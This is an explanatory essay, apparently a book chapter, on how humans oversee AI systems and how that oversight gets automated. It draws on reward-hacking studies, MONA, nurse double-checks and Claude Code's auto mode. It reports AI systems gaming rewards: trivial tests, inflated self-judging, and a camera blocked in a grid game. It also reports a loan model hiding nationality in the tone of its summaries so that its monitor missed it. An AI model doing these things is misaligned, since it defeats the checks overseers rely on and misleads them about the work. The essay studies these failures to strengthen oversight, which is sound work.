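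That summary of the tweet experiment comes from a second group, whose first author is also called Pan. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for a different problem, in which a score stops measuring even the quality it was supposed to measure. They started with 23 college application essays by human writers. A language model acting as judge marked each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the same model acting as author rewrote it. Each essay went through this five times. The judge and the author followed the same written criteria, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

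Pan and colleagues then hired 23 people with humanities degrees or jobs teaching humanities to mark the essays by the same criteria. Three people marked each version, and nobody marked two versions from the same series of rewrites. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the AI judge and the humans gave the original essays similar marks. As the rewriting went on, the judge's marks rose well above the human ones, and by the last version the human marks were falling. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both the judge's marks and the human marks kept rising.

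To test whether GPT-3.5 was simply a poor judge of essays, the researchers also asked it to mark each version without seeing the earlier exchange. These marks stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from taking part in the loop. The inflation was worse when the judge and author could both see three previous rounds than when both could see one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones was no longer statistically significant, although the models had more information in total than when both saw one round.

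Pan and colleagues suspect that a judge and an author with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same way. They didn't test this directly, and 23 essays are a small sample for a subjective task. Still, someone who has followed every step of a project may be a poor judge of its latest result, and a person or model that sees the result fresh may notice that it has become worse.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The judge's marks were still too high, but the human marks also rose in the later versions. A more capable model may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are old by 2026 standards. Later research points to a more serious version of the problem. The full title of *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) states that in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards within the text it is given, can make honest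 models reward hack.

### Resetting the AI after each answer

An operator can stop an AI from accumulating feedback by wiping its memory after every answer. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) included this among its precautions for oracles. Without that memory, an oracle can't recall which arguments worked on the operator before or continue a plan it began in an earlier answer.

An oracle that loses its memory may still have a reason to plan ahead. If its training rewards it for its performance over many questions, it may try to make the later ones easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each reward to depend only on the current answer.

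Resetting also makes the AI less useful. If the manager resets it every night and tells it nothing about the day before, it keeps recommending 20 minutes for bed four while the blocked valve delivers 12. She can restore the correction by including yesterday's setting and reading in each question, but this closes the loop again. An AI with no memory that reads "setting 7, score 7, please improve the score" can still recommend 9. Over-watering depends on the goal and the information in the question, and resetting changes neither.

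### Scoring only unread answers

The counterfactual oracle, introduced earlier as a way to get forecasts that don't influence their own outcome, receives feedback only about answers that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke express its reward as

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value that it had to predict, and S is a score for accuracy. I equals 1 on the rare occasions when the system hides the answer, and 0 otherwise, so even an answer that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would earn nothing.

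The score S must also give the oracle its best expected result when it forecasts honestly. Suppose a crate of tomatoes will sell for either $10 or $20 next week, with equal probability, and the penalty is the square of the error. A forecast of $15 is always wrong by $5, for a penalty of 25. A forecast of $10 has no penalty half the time and a penalty of 100 the other half, which averages 50. The oracle does best by reporting the average it expects. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

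Scoring only unread answers still provides feedback, but not often. If the system hides one answer in 50 and the hypothetical manager asks a question every morning, she gets feedback from only about seven mornings a year. She can get more from each one by asking about all twelve beds at once, since Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one hidden session. She also has to manage without advice on those mornings. If she asks a second oracle the same question instead, the first may anticipate this and predict what will happen when people read the second forecast, which is the kind of prediction that hiding the answer was meant to prevent.

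The hidden answers must also be scored automatically, which rules out vague questions. Scoring some answers requires expensive work that nobody has an immediate reason to do. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment will work, people have to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's prediction. The answers people do read are only as good as this scoring. If an oracle is scored using a moisture meter, it will learn to forecast the meter's readings accurately, but its forecasts won't reveal that the plants are drowning.

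### Rewarding approved steps instead of later outcomes

A more recent method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes the feedback that an AI receives during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system tries actions, and those that lead to high rewards are strengthened. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind designed MONA to prevent reward hacking that needs several steps. This is often harder to detect than single-step reward hacking, because an early step may look harmless and only lead to a reward later.

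Suppose the AI in the greenhouse example can move the moisture meter, and its reward is the daily meter score. If it leaves the meter alone, it scores 5 a day, or 20 over four days. If it spends the first day moving the meter under a dripping pipe, it scores 0 that day and 9 on each of the next three, for a total of 27. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action with the rewards that follow, so the AI learns to move the meter.

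Under MONA, training ignores those later rewards. It adds an action's immediate reward to an approval score from an overseer, here the manager, who judges how useful the action seems for the future. Moving the meter earns 0 on the first day and leaving it alone earns 5, so the AI will learn to leave it alone unless the manager's approval score for moving it is at least 5 points higher. This works even if she doesn't recognise the move as a trick, as long as she sees no particular reason to like it. The AI can still learn plans that take many days, as long as each step makes sense to her in advance.

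Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, and the second on how many of them the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on thorough tests that it hadn't written. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. The setup was artificial in that the researchers first instructed the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to show much change.

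In the second setting, the model had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model avoided mentioning nationality but conveyed it through the tone of its summaries. The monitor missed this, although it checked everything the model wrote. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary presented her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

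Changing the nationality labels made the ordinarily trained model's decisions much worse, which confirmed that it was using them. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without that information. Ordinary training had taught a model to get around its monitor, much as the greenhouse loop learned to satisfy the meter, but a person reading the summaries would struggle to see how.

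The third setting was a simple grid in which a program earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. When training took enough later steps into account, the program learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. With MONA, it pushed in a single box and stopped. Farquhar and colleagues could also make the approval less accurate. Training then had to take more later steps into account for the program to do the task at all, but there was still a range of steps over which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

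These benefits depend on not basing approval on later outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy's decision was correct. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that conveyed nationality led to better decisions. A human overseer could cause the same problem by waiting to see how a step turned out before approving it. So could an overseer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on how well the AI will do. The traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to reward the AI for using the signal.

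Under MONA, observation and vetting thus conflict. A manager would best inform the AI by telling it how every plan turned out, but MONA requires her to judge each step by whether it seems sensible beforehand. People are often poor at this, as the catch rates for step approval suggest, and the AI still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is. The method also rules out good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so a system trained on human approval would have had trouble learning it.

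Because of these costs, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They expected MONA to become useful once AI systems could hide their reward hacking from monitors. Even then, it would not prevent the over-watering in the greenhouse. Each increase in water raises the meter score immediately, so if that score is the immediate reward, training will favour more water even when the AI does not plan ahead. The manager could counteract this by disapproving of any setting above 5, but she would first have to know that 5 was enough.

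## Which functions prevent which harms

The operator's four functions protect against different kinds of harm, so ranking them requires specifying the harm first. *Misuse by the asker* happens when a person wants something harmful and the oracle helps. An *honest error* is a wrong answer. A *misread scope* produces an answer that covers more or less than the operator meant. For example, the manager in the invented greenhouse asks how to save water on bed four and gets a schedule that cuts the supply to all twelve beds. *Persuasive but harmful advice* comes with arguments good enough to convince a careful reader. A *slow side effect*, such as salt building up in the soil, appears long after the action. *Fast irreversible damage*, such as the leak of a confidential file, is complete before anyone can react.

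The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements. Except in the first row, they assume an honest and reasonably competent operator.

| Harm | Question choice | Vetting | Execution | Observation and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the asker | Weak, unless other people must approve the question | None if the asker vets, though a second person could refuse | Some, if the asker needs somebody else to act | Weak: the asker wanted the result and won't report it |
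| Honest error | Some: a narrow question leaves less to get wrong | Strong, if the operator has another source to compare | Some: the error may look wrong on the spot | Strong, if somebody can still undo the damage |
| Misread scope | Strong: precise wording settles what to include | Strong: the operator knows what she meant | Some: she may reach a valve she never asked about | Some: she sees extra effects only where she looks |
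| Persuasive but harmful advice | Some: a number or a "yes" leaves little room for argument | Weak: the argument works on whoever reads it | Weak, unless the person acting hasn't read the argument | Strong: dead plants are evidence whatever the argument was |
| Slow side effect | Some, if the operator asks about side effects | Weak: there is nothing to see yet | Weak: the work ends before the effect appears | Strong, if somebody keeps looking beyond the target |
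| Fast irreversible damage | Strong: the operator can avoid questions that invite such actions | Strong only with a high catch rate, since nobody can repair what gets through | Some: a person may stop at the last moment | None, except to prevent a repeat |

Vetting and observation largely compensate for each other's weaknesses. A company that stops vetting but still watches the results will discover most slow side effects, but it loses one of its main protections against a leaked file. A company that vets thoroughly but never looks at the results keeps that protection and misses most slow side effects. Some harms belong in two rows, such as salt in the soil, which is slow to appear and hard to remove.

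In the first row, the functions help only when a second person is involved, because a malicious operator working alone would use all four to make the harmful plan work.

### Removing one function at a time

A calculation with invented rates shows how much each function can contribute. Suppose an oracle answers 1,000 questions, and 4 per cent of its answers are bad when people ask carelessly. Choosing questions carefully halves this to 2 per cent, or 20 bad answers. Vetting catches 30 per cent of them, which leaves 14. The people who carry out the actions catch 20 per cent of the rest, which leaves an average of 11.2. Each would do one unit of reversible damage, but observation lets somebody intervene early and cuts that damage to a quarter, so the expected harm is 2.8 units.

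Removing a function here means leaving the other three unchanged. For example, if vetting is removed, an automatic "yes" approves every answer. If the person who carries out the actions is removed, a machine carries them out and notices nothing.

| Function removed | Expected harm, reversible damage | Expected harm, irreversible damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Question choice | 5.6 | 22.4 |
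| Vetting | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Human execution | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| Observation | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Observation is the most valuable function in the first column and worthless in the second. The reason is that each function multiplies the harm by a fraction:

1,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 2.8

Removing a function replaces its fraction with 1. Harm quadruples without observation, doubles without question choice, and rises by 43 per cent without vetting and by 25 per cent without human execution. When damage is irreversible, observation can't reduce it, so its fraction is already 1 and removing it changes nothing. The other three functions act before the damage, so their fractions and ranking stay the same.

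Most work falls between these extremes. If a share *r* of the possible damage is reversible, observation multiplies the harm by 1 − 0.75*r*. With these rates, observation reduces harm more than vetting does if over 40 per cent of the damage is reversible, and more than question choice does only if over two-thirds is reversible.

The ranking also depends on how well people do the work. If vetting caught only 13.6 per cent of bad answers, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, removing it would increase harm by about 16 per cent, and vetting would matter less than human execution. If it caught 89 per cent, as Anthropic's automatic check did, removing it would multiply harm by nine. The calculation also treats all bad answers as equally damaging, but a reviewer who catches the most trivial 30 per cent prevents much less harm than one who catches the worst 30 per cent.

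### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the fractions is correct only if the functions fail independently, which means the person at the valve must be as likely to notice a bad schedule that got past vetting as any other bad schedule. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example about AI safety techniques whose arithmetic also applies to people. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail at the same moments, they fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as a single safeguard with a failure rate of 1 per cent. Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that defeat one would defeat others.

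One tired person may perform all four functions. Suppose the hypothetical manager is exhausted on one day in five and prevents nothing on those days. She receives 200 answers while exhausted, and the 4 per cent that are bad do 8 units of damage. On her better days she does better than the earlier rates. Only 1.5 per cent of the other 800 answers are bad. She catches 37.5 per cent of those at her desk and 25 per cent of the rest at the valves, and her observation prevents 93.75 per cent of the remaining damage, which leaves about 0.35 units.

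The total is 8.35 units, about three times the original 2.8, even though each function's average performance across all days is unchanged. Nearly all the harm comes from the days when all the functions fail at once. If four people held the functions and were exhausted on unrelated days, the expected harm would return to 2.8.

Having four people in these roles doesn't help if they all rely on the AI's own account of the situation. For example, the AI might recommend watering bed four and explain that the soil only looks wet because of a slow drain. The manager accepts this at her desk. When she finds standing water at the bed, she remembers the drain and opens the valve. A week later she asks the AI about the yellow leaves, and it attributes them to a lack of nitrogen. She has vetted, carried out and observed with some care, but the same false explanation has misled her each time. A colleague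 who had read that explanation might have done no better, but a gardener who hadn't would probably have questioned watering a bed that already had standing water.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. Banks use it against fraud, because a thief then needs an accomplice, and against mistakes, because two people have to miss the same mistake. An organisation with an oracle could have one person approve the questions, another vet the answers, a third act on them and a fourth examine the results.

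Needing an accomplice does not reliably deter wrongdoing. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), volunteers played a bribery game in which offering a bribe involved two people instead of one. Adding the second person made no difference when they played a single round, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Several reviewers can miss an honest mistake when they share the same false belief, as happened at Citibank in August 2020. The bank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but accidentally sent about $894 million of principal as well. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it and an approver gives it a final review. All three believed that one setting in the payment software would keep the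 principal inside the bank, according to JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*, but the software required three settings. BTW Media adds that the last warning on the screen left out both the total and the fact that principal would leave the bank, so the approver had no new information that might have corrected the error. Firms that had received more than $500 million at first won a court ruling that let them keep it, though Dickinson Bradshaw's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) indicates that the ruling did not stand.

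A larger mistake at the same bank did no lasting damage. Fortune (2025) reports that in April 2024 Citibank's parent company credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the official who checked the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. According to Fortune, no money had left the bank. Both checks before the payment failed, as they had with Revlon, but this time the payment could be reversed and the third employee was looking at different evidence.

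### Two nurses and one dose

More systematic evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy, under which a backup takes over when a part fails. She argues that nobody had tested whether redundancy worked for people.

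Westbrook and her colleagues observed 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70 per cent of the doses, with each nurse working through every step separately. Only about 1 per cent of those checks were independent. In 93 per cent of cases the nurses shared information, for example by naming the drug before the second nurse had looked. The researchers found no association between double-checking and fewer or less serious errors. An observational study can't rule out a small benefit, but this one shows that a hospital can follow its policy on paper while the second nurse mostly confirms what the first has told her.

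*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors in ordering and preparing medicines that staff could still have stopped at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising the mistake.

Independent checks do better, though the improvement is uneven. In a randomised simulation with 82 nurses, which Westbrook also describes, pairs who checked independently found 77.7 per cent of the planted errors, and nurses checking alone found 66.3 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, a second check as good as the first would have raised the figure to about 89 per cent, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Some errors were presumably hard for everybody. Westbrook also blames "social loafing", the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, since individual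 nurses were about 10 per cent less likely to detect an error when working in pairs than when checking alone. The second check still helped experienced nurses, but not those with less than five years' experience.

Other trials also show that two people can catch more errors than one but still miss many. In a simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs who double-checked detected the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 with a single check. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants were also less accurate when they had to analyse information than when they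 only had to match it, which is discouraging for vetting because judging a plan requires analysis.

Loafing also affects people who supervise machines. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants who shared the job of watching an automated system each found 25 per cent fewer failures than participants who worked alone, and the combined team did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their individual performance, the loss disappeared and teams did better than people working alone. People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. In the Berlin experiment behind *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people made less effort when they believed that a robot had already done the work, as Thubron reports in *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency*.

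Better instructions may not be enough to make checks independent, since the Australian hospital's policy already explained the procedure step by step. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or shorten checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads or have no colleague available. It also notes that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. An operator's assistant could easily hesitate to question a plan that the head of the laboratory has approved.

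### When a weak check does harm

Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) argues that a check that catches few errors can do harm beyond the time it takes. Unlike a spare pump, which doesn't affect how hard the first pump works, a second nurse can make the first less careful, so adding her may reduce safety.

This can happen with ordinary numbers. Suppose a reviewer who works alone stops 60 of every 100 harmful answers, so 40 get through. Her company adds a second reviewer, who stops 20 per cent of the harmful answers she misses. If she works as carefully as before, only 32 get through. If she relaxes and stops a quarter fewer, the same drop as in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, she stops 45. He stops 11 of the remaining 55, and 44 get through, four more than when she worked alone. If she had stopped only 30 to begin with, the same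 drop would still leave fewer getting through than before, 62 instead of 70. Adding a weak check therefore does the most harm when the existing check is good.

False assurance, the belief that a check provides more safety than it does, can also change what people attempt. If vetting stops 30 per cent of bad answers, but a greenhouse owner who trusts it acts on 43 per cent more answers of the same quality, about as many bad ones get through as before. The result is worse if the extra answers concern pesticides instead of watering times. *Check Mate*, by Watson and Sides, describes a similar confidence in high-hazard industries, where companies may count human checks as safeguards in a safety case (the documented argument that a site is safe) despite a lack of evidence that the checks work.

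Second checks also take time. Westbrook estimates that each takes 6 to 9 minutes and that together they take about 300 nursing hours a day at one children's hospital, while patients wait for pain relief or antibiotics. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, did find fewer errors with double-checking, 2.12 per 1,000 medicines against 2.98 with a single check. At six minutes a check, preventing one error would take about 116 hours of a second nurse's time. That could be worthwhile to prevent a fatal dose of chemotherapy but not to prevent an error with a vitamin tablet.

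One American hospital has tried doing without double checks. Patient Safety Solutions summarises a 2024 study there of nearly 38,000 high-risk doses given to 4,417 children in intensive care over 40 months. Double checks were not associated with fewer medication events, shorter stays or fewer deaths, and took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 for a single check. The result is reassuring about single checks, but the study counted only medication events that staff reported, so it would have missed errors that nobody noticed. Deaths from a wrong dose may also be too rare for a study of this size to detect a difference.

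The evidence doesn't justify abolishing second checks everywhere. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little good research to tell whether double checking reduces errors or harm. Removing a second person because she rarely catches mistakes would also remove an obstacle to deliberate misuse, an effect none of the medication studies measured.

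Westbrook proposes letting nurses decide when a second check is needed. At the Australian hospital, optional double checks were associated with fewer errors, 29 per 100 doses against 37, although the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful anyway. An organisation with an oracle could similarly reserve its second reviewer for irreversible plans. It could also withhold the AI's explanation from that reviewer at first, and occasionally plant a bad plan to test whether each reviewer stops it.

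## The order in which the functions are automated

Everything an operator does takes time, including second checks. In the invented greenhouse, one cycle takes 61 minutes, of which the AI uses one and the manager uses 60. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only one minute, so an owner who wants quicker or cheaper cycles has to reduce the manager's time. The table shows what happens if software takes over her functions one by one and performs each instantly.

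| Function scripted | Minutes saved | Length of cycle afterwards | AI's share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61 minutes | 2% |
| Execution | 30 | 31 minutes | 3% |
| Observation and feedback | 15 | 16 minutes | 6% |
| Vetting | 10 | 6 minutes | 17% |
| Question choice | 5 | 1 minute | 100% |

Each step saves fewer minutes than the one before but speeds up the cycle by a larger factor. Scripting execution makes the cycle about twice as fast. Scripting question choice saves only five minutes but makes the cycle six times as fast, because by then the manager's questions take up five of the remaining six minutes. With each step, an owner who cares about wages therefore has less reason to continue, but a company racing a competitor has more. The greenhouse needs watering once a day, so its owner would gain only some saved wages from a one-minute cycle.

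The owner would also consider the price of each step. Suppose twelve motorised valves cost $4,000 and the manager earns $20 an hour. The valves save 182.5 hours a year, worth $3,650, so they pay for themselves in about 13 months. An automatic "yes" to every schedule costs nothing and saves about 61 hours a year, worth about $1,200. If he considered only cost, he would automate the vetting first. The table therefore shows only one possible order, and the actual order depends on what software can already do cheaply and what the owner fears.

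### Why people hand over the functions

Gwern expects agents to displace tools partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, which trades securities within fractions of a second, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. A rival who removes the person avoids that limit. The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by replacing the human, and Gwern argues that the company may accept a replacement that is worse in many respects if it is much quicker or cheaper. A company could therefore replace human vetting with a script well before software vets as well as a person does.

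Automation makes trading firms faster but leaves people less able to intervene. Gwern argues that no trading firm can stay profitable with many humans in the loop, so when something fails, people may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount. Gwern's example is Knight Capital, which suffered heavy losses when its automated trading went wrong.

Sometimes a person also makes the result worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program proposed several moves and the human picked one. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People lost the vetting function because it had stopped helping. They kept something close to question choice, since they now contribute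 mostly by preparing openings before the game.

Chess is an unusually easy case, since both players agree on the goal and the result shows who was right. Gwern also gives an example from aviation, doubting whether pilots who oversee autopilots make flying safer, since human error causes most airline accidents. This example is less convincing because accident figures leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

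Humans can also lose control without anyone deciding to remove it, if the number of decisions grows faster than the number of people overseeing them. According to Gwern, the US Air Force relied on drones so heavily that it struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and there were signs that the pressure was leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

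Gwern also argues that an AI can learn more from less data if it chooses which data to collect, much as a medical trial that may stop early can reach its answer with fewer patients. In the hypothetical greenhouse, an AI that can request an extra reading from bed nine when it is unsure will learn more than one that gets the same twelve readings every day. This gives people a reason to hand over observation and some of the question choice even when they are in no hurry. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, since an agent can always refrain from acting and behave as a tool. However, the agent needs enough data to learn when to refrain, and the proof covers only capability, not safety.

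Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He thinks the pressure to adopt them would remain, because people want results more than advice.

The AI's own advice may add to this pressure. Armstrong's essay *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan for some goal within its controller's means. Good plans use every resource well, and the AI is one of the controller's resources. For almost any goal, then, the best plan a clever tool can find is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. People might not recognise such a plan, because it could make the tool an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

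A much simpler AI could give similar advice. If the greenhouse manager asks how to water with less work, the sensible answer is to fit motorised valves and connect them to the AI. One commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that a tool ordered to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that an order to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. In another comment, someone asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Software development since then has resembled this gradual change more than it has resembled the scenario of a scheming tool.

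People have also proposed automation for safety. *Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 paper with the six pieces of advice on questions, suggested automating some of the operators' steps. A script that forwards the day's meter readings is useful against a persuasive oracle because the oracle can't flatter or frighten it into forwarding something else. But the script also can't notice yellow leaves. Automation therefore suits steps that need no judgement, and somebody has to identify those steps correctly.

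### From pasted code to automatic approval

Programmers have automated more of the loop than most other users of AI have. When they first worked with chatbots, they performed every function themselves. A programmer described what she wanted, read the code that came back, pasted it into a file, ran it, and copied any error message into the next question.

Coding agents took over pasting and running code, then sent the output of each command and test straight back to the model. Execution and observation were easy to script together because the result of a command is already text on a computer, so no one has to measure it by hand.

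Human operators kept the job of approving actions for longer. When Anthropic introduced an automatic check as an optional preview earlier in 2026, Claude Code still asked the user by default before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic called this default safe but said it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the questions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules approved almost anything. About 5 per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. Such a program can delete a file or send it elsewhere, just as a direct command can. The share of users with such a rule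 was growing by about a percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic then made the automatic check the default. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans used it unless the user had already chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps, starting the following week. The check is an AI model that reviews each action before it happens. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

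The new default replaced a human check with an automatic one for programmers who had read every prompt. It added a check for those whose rules approved nearly everything, because the software ignores the broadest rules while the automatic check is on. New users now have to turn on step-by-step approval if they want it, whereas until August it was on unless they chose to stop using it.

Anthropic justified the change partly on safety grounds, because the automatic check had stopped far more planted commands than its paid testers had. It also had a commercial reason. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pieces of work in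 the morning. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve a measured score, so they can test a change, read the result and choose the next change while everyone is asleep. Like the greenhouse AI with its moisture meter, they rely on a measurement, and their work is limited by how good that measurement is.

The same engineers still keep some actions for themselves. Nuro's engineer checks each review that Claude writes of other people's code before it goes out, and a manager at Garner Health won't let Claude send messages to colleagues on its own. An engineer at Gusto goes back to verifying each step by hand when a session can change live systems. A vendor chose these customers to interview, but their exceptions make sense because each concerns an action that affects somebody else or is hard to undo.

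### Does interruption replace approval?

People who stop approving every action can still watch and interrupt. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that as users of Claude Code gained experience, they let it run without manual approval more often and also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent, where a turn is the stretch of work between starting and stopping. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising.

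That is plausible, but interruptions per turn are a poor measure of supervision, because a turn without approvals can contain many more actions. Suppose a new user's turns have 5 actions each and an experienced user's have 20. If the new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns and the experienced user 9 per cent, the new user would step in once per 100 actions and the experienced user once per 222, less than half as often. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

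The reasons for interrupting Claude raise the same doubt as the rejected plans described earlier. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user wanted to take the next step themselves. A correction may well prevent harm, but most of these interruptions seem to be about getting the work done.

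The study also compares groups of users, so it can't show that the same people who approved everything in advance interrupted more. Users who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after 20. Experienced users may take on harder projects, which need more correction whatever the settings.

An attentive user can stop a long search in the wrong folder, but even an attentive user can't stop a leak that has already happened. Interruption therefore seems to replace approval as a way of steering the work, but there is little evidence that it provides the same protection. Researchers could test this by planting dangerous actions in sessions without manual approval and counting how many of them users stop in time.

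Anthropic found a related pattern among customers who build products on Claude. It analysed individual tool calls, the requests through which a model acts. A human seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. However, customers may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

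Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases), and in 11 per cent it asks for approval or confirmation. A user who relies on these questions lets the AI partly decide what she checks.

### The next bottleneck

Most software companies have another check after step approval. A programmer submits finished work as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that a colleague usually reviews before accepting it. This review is closer to plan approval, since the reviewer sees the whole change at once. It was designed for the speed at which people write code.

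In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

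The company made up most of the difference with software. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a human approved without a comment stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began to accept some changes on automatic approval alone.

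These percentages don't show how much the reviewers' workload grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and later about 211 of the 310, more than twice as many. The number that no human reviewed still rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be accepted. But programmers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, and the researchers had no data on outages or how hard the code would be to maintain. They also chose a favourable case, a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

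Other companies report the same bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 10,000 developers by the vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests and spent 91 per cent more time on review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has said that human code review became a constraint, and called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

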